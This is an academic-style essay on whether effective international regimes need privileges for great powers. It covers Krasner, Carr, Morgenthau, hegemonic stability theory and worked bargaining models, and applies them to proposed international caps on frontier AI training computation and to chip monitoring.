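# Do Effective International Regimes Require Great-Power Privilege? The Realist Case and Limits on AI

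## The claim and the view it opposes

International regimes are the agreed rules, procedures and bodies through which states govern a particular subject, such as trade, whaling or nuclear weapons. Many of them treat states unequally. Five countries can each block a resolution of the United Nations Security Council, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the same five keep nuclear weapons while its other members renounce them. Scholars of the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by the power and interests of states, tend to think the strongest states would not join without such privileges. Their opponents, many of them international lawyers, answer that states comply with rules they consider fair, and that privileges for a few make the others less likely to comply. This old dispute now extends to proposals to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which very few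 countries can build.

### Regimes, great powers, effectiveness and durability

The standard definition of a regime comes from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which lists four parts: principles (beliefs about fact, cause and right), norms (standards of behaviour stated as rights and obligations), rules (specific commands and prohibitions) and decision-making procedures. Krasner treated the principles and norms as the core, so states that change them have replaced or ended the regime, while a change to rules or procedures alone is a change within it.

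Special treatment is hard to place in this scheme. In Krasner's example, the trade rules of the 1970s gave developing countries preferences that broke the norm of treating all trading partners alike. Industrial countries described these preferences as temporary departures that each developing country would give up as it grew richer, while those speaking for the developing world saw a new norm of redistribution. Privileges for strong states raise the same dispute over whether they are temporary exceptions or the purpose of the arrangement.

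A great power here means a state so strong on the issue being regulated that a regime without it would largely fail. The status therefore depends on the issue. Saudi Arabia has it for limits on oil output and for little else. E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* reports a more general test used by the British historian E. H. Carr, under which a great power needs economic or military strength and a foreign policy of its own.

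A regime's effectiveness is how far it achieves its purpose, which is different from how many countries join it or comply with it. If a treaty caps emissions above the level any country planned to emit, every country can join and comply without the air getting any cleaner.

Durability means how long members stay and comply once power and circumstances change. Krasner built some of this into the definition of a regime, which excludes arrangements that shift with every shift in power. He cited the political scientist Robert Jervis, who refused to call the restraints both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing sanctuaries, a regime because they rested on short-term calculation. The political economist Susan Strange, writing in the same volume, thought most so-called regimes were no sturdier and were "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived interests changed.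 If Strange is right, neither privilege nor fairness will make much difference to how long a regime lasts.

### Forms of privilege

The two main kinds of privilege are control privileges and exemptions. A control privilege gives a state special rights over decisions, though the rules may still bind it. An exemption releases a named state, or a class of states, from an obligation that binds the others. Under selective enforcement, the rules are formally equal but nobody applies them to strong states or their friends, so it is neither kind of privilege.

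| Form | What the holder gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Power to block a decision alone | Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can stop a substantive resolution |
| Permanent seat | A place in the deciding body without election | Britain, France, Italy and Japan sat permanently on the Council of the League of Nations, where the unanimity rule gave elected members a veto too |
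| Weighted vote | More votes than other members | The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, enough to block decisions that need 85 percent |
| Exemption | Freedom from an obligation | The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to give up their weapons at once |
| Lighter inspection | Fewer or narrower checks | Those five powers choose which civilian nuclear sites to offer to international inspectors; other members must declare all their nuclear material |
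| Selective enforcement | Immunity in practice | In November 2003 European Union finance ministers suspended deficit proceedings against France and Germany, though the budget rules covered both |

A state can have control over a regime without being exempt from its rules. The United States can block major decisions of the International Monetary Fund, but it owes the Fund the same treaty obligations as other members. Some forms of control do come close to exemption. If a regime punishes breaches by a vote that one member can veto, that member is nearly exempt, even if the text gives all members equal duties. A veto over enforcement lets a state break obligations it has accepted without being punished, whereas a veto over new rules protects it from having obligations imposed without its consent.

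### The realist claim, step by step

Laid out as an argument, the claim that effective regimes require great-power privilege has four steps:

1. A regime fails at its purpose if the great powers stay out.
2. The great powers can afford to stay out.
3. Only privilege brings them in.
4. The other states accept the privilege, and the regime still achieves its purpose.

The claim that a regime fails without the great powers is nearly true by definition, given what "great power" means here. It remains open which states qualify in a given field, and for how long.

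Whether a state can do without membership depends on its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it never joins or if it leaves. Strength alone does not make this option a good one. A very strong country may still fear an arms race, and it has to compare membership with the world that would follow its refusal, which may be much worse than today's.

The argument depends mostly on the word "only" in the third step. A great power might also join because equal limits restrain its rival, because others pay it, or because exclusion would hurt its trade. The theorists Krasner called modified structuralists accept the realist picture of self-interested states, but still expect regimes to matter when states acting alone would all end up worse off. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties do better by mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat. That model requires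 no special rights. At the other extreme, where states care only about their advantage over one another, Krasner held that regimes cannot be relevant at all. Two such rivals would each refuse any privilege that favoured the other. So the case for privilege has to be made for situations in between, where a great power would gain something from a regime but not enough to accept it on equal terms.

The last step combines two predictions, and one can be true without the other. Weaker states may sign under pressure and evade the rules afterwards. Or they may accept the privilege willingly while the privileged states keep doing what the regime was supposed to prevent. For example, every fishing state could join an agreement that exempted the largest fleet from its catch limit, and that fleet could still wipe out the fish.

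The claim also comes in three strengths. In the weakest version, great powers must gain from joining. Hardly anyone denies this, and it doesn't imply inequality, since a treaty with identical duties for all can leave a strong state better off. In the second version, great powers must hold control privileges. A great power that joins an effective regime, has the same vote as every other member and stays would count against this. In the strongest version, great powers must be exempt from the rules themselves. A great power that accepts and obeys the same limits as others would count against this, even if it holds a veto over future decisions. Evidence that strong states bargain hard for their interests supports only the first version.

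### Carr, Morgenthau and Mearsheimer

The claim combines arguments from several writers, and no single realist sets out all four steps. The three writers who have done most to make it plausible each have doubts about some part of it.

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), Carr denied that law stands above politics. As E-International Relations summarises his argument, international law has no executive, no legislature and no court that binds everyone. A treaty must also apply standard rules to members that differ enormously in size and power, and a nation will drop an obligation that endangers its security. Carr compared the interpreter of treaties to a church, which keeps more of the faithful when it reads its dogma loosely and provokes secessions when it reads it strictly. His argument supports the view that strong states will not tolerate rigid, equal rules.

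But Carr was critical of privilege. He called the validity of treaties a "weapon used by the ruling nations to maintain their supremacy". Another essay from E-International Relations quotes his remark that "international order" is a slogan of those strong enough to impose it on others. He also thought the League of Nations had declined because Britain and France turned it into "a tool of the satisfied Powers", a phrase quoted in *Edward Hallett Carr*. By 1942 he was arguing that a durable peace required the powerful to enforce their decisions "with vigour and impartiality". On his account, privilege failed in the League, which counts against the prediction that other states will accept privilege and that the regime's purpose will survive it.

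Hans Morgenthau, a German-born lawyer who became the leading American realist of the mid-century, observed that strong states can easily break international law or enforce it, while small states depend on powerful friends. According to E-International Relations, he also said that states observe the great majority of international rules without compulsion because it suits them, and that enforcement becomes an acute problem only where a rule directly affects the relative power of the states concerned. Later users of his work often leave out this limit, which implies that the realist claim should be strongest for weapons and weakest for matters such as postal services. Morgenthau also read the United Nations Charter as government by the great powers. Privilege had brought the United States and the Soviet Union into the organisation but could not make them cooperate, and in *Politics among Nations*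 (1948) he judged the result largely ineffective because the two did not agree on what the organisation was for.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, goes further. He argued in "The False Promise of International Institutions", a mid-1990s article, that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialised states. This implies that great powers will shape regimes to suit themselves and ignore rules that stop suiting them, but not that a regime designed around their privileges would be effective. Anyone who recommends privilege as the way to make a regime work is more optimistic about regimes than Mearsheimer is.

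### Describing great-power rights without endorsing them

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar, thought that states form a society with common rules as well as a system of rivals. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that a state is a great power only if other states, and its own leaders and people, recognize it as having special rights and duties. The duties include managing crises, limiting wars and preserving the general balance of power. Bull thought that great powers could contribute to order by carrying out these duties, but he warned that they cannot spell out the full extent of their special position, because international society rests on the idea that states are equals and writing the hierarchy down would cause more resentment than the order could bear. This is a practical difficulty for treaty drafters, who would have to put any great-power privileges in writing.

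The lawyer Gerry Simpson studied cases where states wrote great-power privilege into law. Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, traced how a legal order founded on sovereign equality has accommodated the great powers since the start of the nineteenth century. He calls the result "legalised hegemony", by which he means the dominance of a group of states rather than a single one. As he restates the definition in a later essay, it exists where minor powers recognise the superior status of "a powerful elite of states" as a political fact, where that status brings constitutional privileges, rights and duties, and where the elite's members deal with each other roughly as equals. The weaker states' consent is therefore part of his definition, whereas the realist argument predicts that consent and could be wrong. Simpson (2013), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, considers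 how such dominance might be restrained where it endangers legal order, and also the case for encouraging it where a larger political goal is at stake. He does not treat its long history as a justification.

### The case for even-handed rules

The opposing view starts from the observation that states obey many rules that nobody forces on them. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" when those it addresses believe that it came about and operates by the right process. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995) he added a second component, distributive justice, so that fairness covers both how states make a rule and who gains or loses by it. The two can conflict, because a correct procedure can produce a lopsided bargain. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*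 (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) likewise proposes judging procedures and outcomes separately.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had both served in the United States government, reached a similar position by studying treaties. In "On Compliance" (1993), they argued that states generally intend to keep their agreements, and that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or the time needed to adjust. On this view, reporting, technical help and persuasion work better than punishment in most cases. In their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that a norm's legitimacy depends on three conditions: a fair and accepted procedure, equal application without invidious discrimination, and a minimum of substantive fairness. Selective enforcement violates the second condition. This is partly why the Chayeses distrusted sanctions, which in practice only strong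 states can impose.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose conventions are open to countries outside Europe, provides some supporting evidence. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that states that had no part in drafting some of these conventions refused to ratify them because they saw them as lacking legitimacy, and pressed for a more representative process at the United Nations. This example is only suggestive, because a government that dislikes a treaty's content also has reason to complain about the procedure. High rates of compliance are ambiguous too. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected to the Chayeses in 1996 that states may comply because most treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

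Franck and the Chayeses claim that states comply more readily with rules they regard as fair, which is weaker than claiming that states comply only with equal rules. Franck expressly allowed for unequal shares, provided that those who receive less also benefit. This theory is largely compatible with a privilege that other states think justified, perhaps because its holders carry heavier duties.

The realist and fairness arguments are partly about different states. Realists mostly ask what will bring the strongest states into a regime, while the lawyers ask what will make everyone else comply. Both could be right, in which case a regime might need privileges to gain essential members but, by granting those privileges, lose the compliance it needs from other states. Second-tier states matter most here, because they have no special rights in a regime but could build the restricted technology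 or help others build it. How bad the conflict is depends on the type of privilege. A second-tier state may accept a great power's veto more easily than its exemption from a limit that everyone else observes.

### What limits on AI would be

Companies train the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, by running vast numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to how capable a system will be, because better methods get more out of the same chips, but it requires chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can find and count. Proposed limits therefore concentrate on two measures. A cap on training computation would forbid any training run above a set number of operations, or permit it only under licence. Under chip monitoring, governments would register large data centres, track sales of advanced chips and let inspectors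 check what the chips are used for. No treaty currently imposes such limits. Tallberg and colleagues describe the existing arrangements, which partly overlap and have no central institution, as a "regime complex". The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the leading systems and either country could continue without the other, so a cap that left one of them out would not stop frontier AI from advancing. Roberts and colleagues added the European Union in 2024, arguing that so few places could develop and regulate AI that an agreement between the three might be enough to reduce the main risks, "legitimacy questions aside". The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose firms supply advanced chips or the machines and materials for making them, would be second-tier states in such a regime.

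## Hegemonic stability theory

Hegemonic stability theory holds that international regimes are strongest when one state, the hegemon, is much stronger than all the others. Economists and political scientists developed it in the 1970s, mainly to explain why world trade and finance had been open and orderly in some periods and not in others. It matters to the realist argument because it gives a reason why a very strong state would want a regime. In one version of the theory, the hegemon pays for an order that benefits everyone. In the other, it imposes an order that favours itself, and only this version predicts great-power privilege.

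### From the Great Depression to a general theory

The theory began with the economist Charles Kindleberger, who asked in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) why the slump had been so deep and so long. According to Cohen's history of the theory, *A Really Big Question* (2008), Kindleberger's explanation was that no country had taken responsibility for the system. He concluded that the world economy needed "one stabilizer", a country that would keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when times were bad and supply emergency credit in a crisis. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States could afford to but was unwilling.

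The political scientists who took up Kindleberger's idea wrote about national interest rather than his themes of leadership and responsibility. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that a hegemon prefers open trade because it raises the hegemon's income and, while it leads in technology, its growth. Openness also gives it leverage over its partners, since a large economy that trades only a small part of its output loses less than they do if trade stops. It can attract other states with access to its market, or put pressure on them by withholding aid, by competing ruinously in third countries or, against the weakest, by using force. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the realist Robert Gilpin extended the argument to the whole international order. He argued that the most powerful states create a system to advance their own interests,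 and that rising powers try to change its rules for as long as they gain more than they lose by doing so.

Robert Keohane named the theory in a 1980 paper, though he did not accept it. In his summary, quoted by Cohen, domination by a single country is "most conducive to the development of strong international regimes", so that country's decline should weaken the regimes.

The historical evidence is mixed. Krasner divided the years since 1820 into six periods, based on tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income and the concentration of trade within regional blocs. He then compared these periods with the rise and decline of Britain and the United States. The theory explained three of them: the opening of trade up to 1879, the modest closure of 1880–1900 and the opening of 1945–1960. It did not fully explain why trade grew before 1914, when Britain was already declining, or why there was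 no clear turn to protection as the American lead shrank after 1960. It fitted the interwar years worst, because the United States was by then the strongest economy but raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930. Krasner left open whether the United States was strong enough to do otherwise, since its share of world trade was only 26 percent larger than the next country's, while Britain's share in the late nineteenth century had been about double the next country's. Even so, the case suggests that a state can have most of a hegemon's strength and still not lead.

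### When one state pays for everyone

Kindleberger's version is based on the economics of public goods. People can enjoy a public good without paying for it, and one person's use leaves just as much for others. Groups usually supply too little of such goods because each member would rather let someone else pay. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson described an exception he called a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost. Olson's term does not refer to special rights.

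Suppose that a stable monetary system costs 100 to run and is worth 300 to all states together. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefit gains 120, so it comes out 20 ahead even if it pays for everything. The other states share benefits of 180 and pay nothing. If the large state's share then falls to 30 percent, its benefit is 90, which is less than the cost, and it stops paying, although the system is still worth three times what it costs. The same arithmetic therefore explains both why a hegemon provides order and why its decline might end it. (Economists have since tested how such groups behave in laboratory experiments.)

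The example fits poorly with the realist case because the hegemon takes part and carries the entire cost without a veto, extra votes or an exemption.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, found a similar pattern in NATO, the American-led alliance. In their model, each ally decides how much to spend on defence based on what the others already provide. Forces that deter an attack on one ally help protect them all, so each ally's spending gives the others a reason to spend less. The ally that values defence most ends up bearing a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits. To test this, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen members by the size of their economies and by the share of national product they spent on defence in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where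 1 would be an exact match. The clearest exception was Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola and had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. The sample is still small and covers only one year, and the American budget also paid for commitments outside NATO.

They also argued that small allies usually have the advantage in bargaining over how to share the burden. A large ally hurts itself more by withholding its forces, and it has less to gain from bargaining, because even a generous concession from a small ally adds little to the common defence. Realists normally expect the stronger party to get the better terms. Which view is right depends partly on what each state could expect outside the arrangement.

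A state that pays more than its share may still want something in return. In a footnote, Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that an ally might provide extra forces in exchange for more influence over alliance policy. An ally that got the policy it wanted would value the alliance more and spend more on it. So the public-goods version allows control privileges as a reward for carrying the cost, but it doesn't make them a condition of joining, since a state that gains 20 by paying alone would pay without them. It gives no reason to exempt the hegemon, because an exempt hegemon would withhold the largest contribution to the good it wants the regime to provide.

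### When the hegemon imposes the rules

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) and *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner 1989) distinguished this benevolent account from a harsher one, in which the hegemon uses its strength to make others pay or to set rules in its own favour. In the monetary example, it might extract 60 from the other states by threatening to close its market. It would then gain 80 instead of 20, and the others would gain 120 instead of 180, which still leaves them better off than with no system.

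This coercive version does predict that a hegemon will take privileges because it can, whereas realists claim that a great power would refuse to join on equal terms. A hegemon that extracts 60 from its partners might have paid the full 100 itself if they had successfully resisted, so the privileges in its regime don't show that it would have stayed out without them.

American trade policy after 1945 fits neither version neatly. As Krasner describes it, the United States used its economic leverage to make Britain end its imperial trade preferences. But it also let weaker states depart from free trade, accepting the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions to keep those countries in its sphere of influence. In 1955 it obtained its own exemption, a waiver with no time limit for its restrictions on farm imports.

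### Whether regimes need a hegemon

Snidal pointed out that both versions depend on the assumptions that the regime supplies a public good and that states cannot act collectively. The first assumption limits how widely the theory applies. Access to a market, for example, is not a public good, because a country can open its market to one partner and close it to another.

The second assumption fails if some states are large enough to make a difference and few enough to watch one another. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a group a "k-group". Suppose the declining hegemon and a rising state now each receive 30 percent of the benefit from the monetary system. Neither would pay the full cost of 100 for a benefit of 90. But if each agrees to pay 50 as long as the other does too, each gains a net 40, and each knows that the system will end if either stops paying.

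Snidal went further and showed with simple formal models that a hegemon's decline can make the outcome better overall, and more fairly distributed, than it was at the height of the hegemon's power. For example, an improvement to the monetary system might cost another 100 and add 200 to the total benefit. A hegemon with a 40 percent share would gain only 80 and would not pay for it, but two states with 30 percent each would gain 120 between them and could pay for it together. Hovi and Rasch's *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (1986) considers Snidal's reasoning flawed but uses a different model to support the conclusion that cooperation can survive hegemonic decline. Neither result shows that a small group will actually form. Bailin's *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (2001) argues that great powers can jointly act as a "group hegemon" in economic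 crises, but only with an institutional arrangement that shapes how they behave.

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) accepted that American power had helped create the post-war economic regimes, but argued that they could survive its decline because a regime is easier to maintain than to create. Its members have already negotiated the rules and set up the organisation. Keohane also thought that states could create new regimes without a hegemon if their shared interests were strong enough, though not easily.

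At the time, economic cooperation seemed to be surviving the end of American hegemony. The United States' share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter by the mid-1970s. But, as Cohen points out, the decline had mostly levelled off by the end of the 1980s, and Keohane later conceded that his title had been premature. If the United States was still the hegemon, the survival of its regimes is weak evidence of how they would fare without it.

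The treaty record gives the older theory more support on the creation of agreements. In *Hegemonic Globalization*, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) assembled a database of 77,000 agreements from 1800 to 2020 and found that hegemons spur treaty-making. In their theory, countries trade more when their policies are similar, and a hegemon brings other countries' policies into line with its own. Counting treaties does not show whether they gave the hegemon special rights.

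### Strong states that bind themselves

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, gave another reason why a hegemon might accept equal obligations. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied the settlements that followed major wars. The leading state could try to dominate the others, but they might resist or keep their distance, and coercion uses up resources. So it has reason to offer a bargain in which it limits its power and the weaker states agree to an order that will still serve its interests after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry called this strategic restraint. The last step of the realist argument rests on the assumption that other states will consent to privilege, but in Ikenberry's account the strong state must give up some of its freedom to get their consent.

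A state can restrain itself in this way without accepting equality with weaker states. The order created after 1945, one of Ikenberry's main cases, included the Security Council veto and weighted voting in the International Monetary Fund. That order is evidence against the strongest realist claim, that great powers must be exempt from the rules, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that they must have special control over decisions.

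Realists can reply that a state strong enough to bind itself to rules can also free itself later. For example, the United States has blocked new appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since the Obama administration, and the body has had too few judges to hear any case since 2019. The United States needed no special right to do this, because appointments require consensus and any member can object.

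### A model of power and rules

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas 2025) combines several of these arguments in a formal model. In each period, the leading country chooses either a power-based or a rules-based trade regime. Under a power-based regime, countries bargain over tariffs and the strong get better terms. Under a rules-based regime, concessions must be reciprocal and apply to all members, which protects the weak. The leader bears a fixed cost to move from power to rules, but none to move back. Leadership passes between countries by chance, but gradually, so a hegemon becomes merely "dominant", with a smaller lead, before it can lose its place.

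The results depend on whether the large country is a hegemon or a dominant country. When a small country opens its economy to a large partner, its firms invest in exporting to that partner, which can then demand better terms. A small country still gains something from trading with a dominant country on those terms, so it will trade without the protection of rules, and the dominant country does better by relying on power. A hegemon could demand terms that leave the small country worse off than with no agreement. The small country therefore refuses to deal unless rules protect it, and the hegemon does better under rules. In the numerical example, each of two countries receives 1 per period under rules. If a hegemon chooses power, both receive 0. If a dominant country chooses power, it receives 1.1 and the other country 0.8.

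In the basic model, only a hegemon replaces power with rules. A dominant country that made the change would have to bear the burden of it and give up its 0.1 advantage. If it expected other dominant countries to make the change, it would do better to wait and leave it to the next one. But once rules exist, dominant countries may keep them. A dominant country that drops the rules gains 0.1 per period while it leads and loses 0.2 per period when another dominant country leads under power, so it keeps them if it expects to spend enough of the future in the weaker position.

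Rules last only if countries care enough about the future, the burden of creating rules is moderate, and leadership changes hands often enough. If the burden is very light, a dominant country drops the rules because it knows the next hegemon will restore them. If it is very heavy, not even a hegemon will take it on. When Carvalho and colleagues raised a dominant country's chance of keeping its position each period from 10 percent to 99 percent, the possibility of lasting rules almost disappeared.

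In this model, a state with overwhelming strength wants equal rules, while one with a smaller lead wants special terms, which is nearly the reverse of what realists expect. However, the hegemon's preference for rules is an assumption, chosen partly to fit the conduct of Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Without it, no country in the model would ever create rules, though countries might keep rules that arose in exceptional circumstances, such as after a world war. The reasoning is also specific to trade, where a small country can protect itself by refusing to deal, a protection it doesn't have against a great power's weapons.

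The model also gives privilege a role in a version called "rules-lite", where a reform can give a dominant country extra benefits at the others' expense if it is about to abandon the rules. A reform that gives just enough to keep the country in is called "optimal appeasement". A larger concession takes more from the others without adding stability. At the maximum concession, a dominant leader and its partners receive just what they would get under power, and the rules help only when the leader is a hegemon. These concessions go to whichever country leads at the time, whereas the Security Council veto belongs to five named states however their power changes.

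### Two leading powers

Hegemonic stability theory offers much less guidance when two states lead. Krasner expected a few very large states at different levels of development to produce a closed trading system, because the less advanced would fear dependence and the others could not easily force them to open. A k-group of two could cooperate if each state can see what the other does, but the arithmetic does not determine which of the many possible ways of dividing the burden they would choose.

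Carvalho and colleagues extend their model to two dominant countries that choose at the same time. Each would do best by using its market power while the other follows the rules, but each would rather both follow the rules than both use their power. If the rules need both countries' support, they can last if the short-term gain from breaking them is not too large. If one country's support is enough, each is tempted to leave it to the other to support the rules, and there is always some chance that both will choose power. Rules survive more easily among many countries with little market power than between two large ones. A follow-up paper, Carvalho, Goulart and colleagues' *Sustaining International Rules in a Multipolar World*, finds that a few joint leaders will also follow the rules if their joint leadership is short-lived and each has a strong enough prospect of becoming hegemon later.

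Limits on weapons or frontier AI resemble the case in which both leaders are needed. One rich state can fund a monetary system for everybody, but it cannot limit itself in its rival's place. Free-riding is then less of a problem than the gain from breaking the limit first, which may be far larger in a military or technological race than in trade. The theory also does not settle what terms the two states would demand. Each might insist on a veto as protection against the other, or both might accept identical limits.

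## Bargaining models of who joins and on what terms

Bargaining models treat membership of a regime as a deal that any state can refuse. Hegemonic stability theory leaves open what terms the strongest states would demand. Bargaining models address this by calculating how much a great power must receive before it joins, and whether the other states would still gain from the deal after giving it that much. Nobody knows the true figures in a real negotiation, but hypothetical ones help to show when privilege is the only way to bring a great power in and when something else would work.

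### The joining condition

A state joins if

benefit − cost ≥ outside option

where the benefit is what it gains from the regime and the cost is what it loses by keeping the rules. The condition has to hold for the great power and, separately, for every other state whose membership matters. A concession that wins over the great power can still sink the regime if it leaves an essential smaller state with less than its own outside option.

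Even a strong state's outside option can be worse than the status quo. If refusing to join would set off an arms race that left a great power 5 units worse off than it is today, it would accept a regime that gave it no privilege and left it 4 units worse off.

The same reasoning makes it harder to interpret the consent of smaller states. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber studied European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement, and argued that some members of such arrangements are worse off than before the arrangement existed. They join because its beneficiaries have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still gain if the losers stayed out. If a state's payoff was 0 before the arrangement and is −1 as a member, it will still join if exclusion would now give it −2, so its consent shows only that it preferred membership to being left out.

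### A worked example

Suppose one great power and five smaller states are negotiating a limit on some technology. The regime achieves nothing without the great power, and any state that stays out gets 0. Under equal rules, the great power would gain 10 from the regime but lose 14 by keeping the limit, so it stays out. Each smaller state would gain 6 and lose 3.

The smaller states could exempt the great power from half the limits. This would halve its cost to 7, but the regime would also restrain less, so suppose everyone's benefit falls by a fifth. Alternatively, the smaller states could keep equal rules and each pay the great power 1.

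| Terms | Great power | Each smaller state | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rules | 10 − 14 = −4 (stays out) | 6 − 3 = 3, if it joined | 11, if it joined |
| Half exemption | 8 − 7 = 1 | 4.8 − 3 = 1.8 | 10 |
| Equal rules with payments | 10 − 14 + 5 = 1 | 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 | 11 |

The great power joins on either set of terms and gets the same from both. The smaller states do better by paying than by granting the exemption. The table makes the exemption look better for them than it is, because it leaves out whatever they lose by being subordinate. That loss could include status, influence over later decisions or safety from a neighbour that keeps what they have given up.

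Payments aren't always better than an exemption. The exemption saves the great power 7 but reduces the six states' combined benefits by 8. If it reduced benefits by only a tenth, the loss would be 4, the great power would get 2 and each smaller state 2.4, so all of them would prefer the exemption to the payments (again ignoring subordination). The two are equally good for the group as a whole when the exemption reduces benefits by 17.5 percent. An exemption therefore makes sense when it saves the great power more than all the states together lose in benefits.

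The smaller states also have to make the payments. If each pays 1, any one of them can withhold its share and the great power will still get 0, just enough to keep it in. If each pays only 0.8, the great power gets exactly 0 and every contribution is essential, so a state that withheld its share would bring down a regime worth 2.2 to it. A k-group of five might manage this, but it would be much harder to convince each of fifty contributors that its share was decisive.

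If the smaller states' outside option rises to 1, the privileged regime, which gives each of them 1.8, survives only if subordination lowers their payoff by at most 0.8. The paying regime gives each of them 2 and survives easily. A state with a good alternative, such as one that could build the technology itself, is therefore the most likely to reject an unequal regime, even if the privilege harms it no more than it harms others.

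If the great power's cost under equal rules is 30 instead of 14, payments alone fail too. It would lose 20 by joining, and the smaller states' total surplus is only 15. A half exemption alone also fails, because the great power would still get 8 − 15 = −7. Combining the two can work, since the smaller states would have a total surplus of 9 under the exemption and could pay 7 of it to bring the great power up to 0. Each smaller state would keep only 0.4, so a small loss from subordination would end the deal.

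A veto works differently because it protects against future losses without reducing present ones. Suppose that the great power loses only 8 under today's rules, so that it gains 2 on balance by joining, but it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the others will later outvote it and impose a further limit, with a loss of 12. Its expected gain is 2 − 3 = −1, so it stays out. A veto over new limits restores the expected gain to 2. A right to leave would do the same if the great power could leave before the new limit took effect and without penalty. It therefore needs the veto only if leaving later would be difficult or damaging.

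### Payments where security is at stake

Payments are less reliable when the limit affects the great power's own strength. Suppose the figures in the example are yearly, and the great power has kept the limit for some years in return for 5 a year. It has now lost its technological lead, so leaving the regime would put it 3 below where it started. The smaller states can then cut the payment from 5 to 1 and the great power will still stay, because −4 + 1 = −3. A great power that foresees this has good reason to refuse at the start.

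This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will have no reason to keep its promise later. Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies preventive war, attacks prompted by a first-strike advantage, and bargaining over issues that affect future bargaining power. The smaller states could pay everything in advance, but then they would have to trust the great power not to take the money and leave.

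The other states also cannot compensate a country for some losses. A country that has let a rival overtake it may be unable to buy back the lead, and if it fears attack or domination, money is poor compensation. Its cost is then more like 30 than 14. Even when the loss is less severe, the other states may have nothing the country wants. Caro-Burnett (2020) notes in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* that the United Nations Charter does not mention payments between countries to compensate those its decisions affect. Foreign aid could serve as payment, but it is often tied to particular uses.

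A state with privilege does not have to trust a promise of future payment, an advantage the earlier arithmetic left out. An exempt state keeps its capability, and a state with a veto can cast it without anyone's help. This may be the strongest reason to expect privilege in security regimes, even where payments would leave everyone better off if the promises were kept. However, an exemption requires smaller states to trust a promise instead if the great power has agreed to give it up later. They stop developing the technology while the great power continues, so they will have less leverage to hold it to that promise.

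States sometimes bargain over power directly. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state wouldn't reassure a declining one by reducing its own expected future strength, and observes that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes for this kind of reason. Equal, simultaneous limits on both sides could keep the balance between them from shifting. Such limits require no payment or privilege, but each side must be able to see that the other is complying.

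### How power divides the gains

In the example with payments, all six states do at least as well as they would without a regime if the smaller states pay the great power a total of between 4 and 15. At 4, the smaller states share the entire net gain of 11, and at 15 the great power gets all of it. The joining condition doesn't determine which total they will agree on.

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that students of regimes had neglected how states choose among cooperative outcomes that favour different states. Most had borrowed from economics the idea of market failure, in which states miss a gain that all could share because they lack information or cannot monitor one another. A well-designed institution can then make some states better off at no one's expense. But once states reach the Pareto frontier, where no state can gain unless another loses,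 better institutional design is of little help. Krasner argued that the states' relative power then mostly decides which outcome they choose.

For example, two countries may need a common technical standard. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both adopt its own standard, 1 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they differ. Neither has a reason to cheat once they have chosen, so inspectors and penalties are unnecessary. They disagree only about which standard to adopt, and the country that loses less by waiting, or has already built its network, will probably get its way.

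Krasner tested this view on four parts of global communications. States disputed the basic principles of international radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). Power in both was very unequal, and no regime formed because the stronger states could do as they pleased. Regimes formed for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where power was more evenly spread and uncoordinated action would have hurt everyone. States allocated the spectrum with little conflict before the 1970s. New technologies then changed which states had power and what they wanted, and the institutions changed too.

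These cases support the realists on who gets the better terms, but they fit less well with the idea that regimes require privilege. In the two areas where a few states were most dominant, no regime formed. The strong states did not need one, and the weaker states apparently had nothing to offer that would have changed their minds. Where regimes did form, a state that got the outcome it preferred did not necessarily get special rights, because a common standard binds every state equally even if one country chose it.

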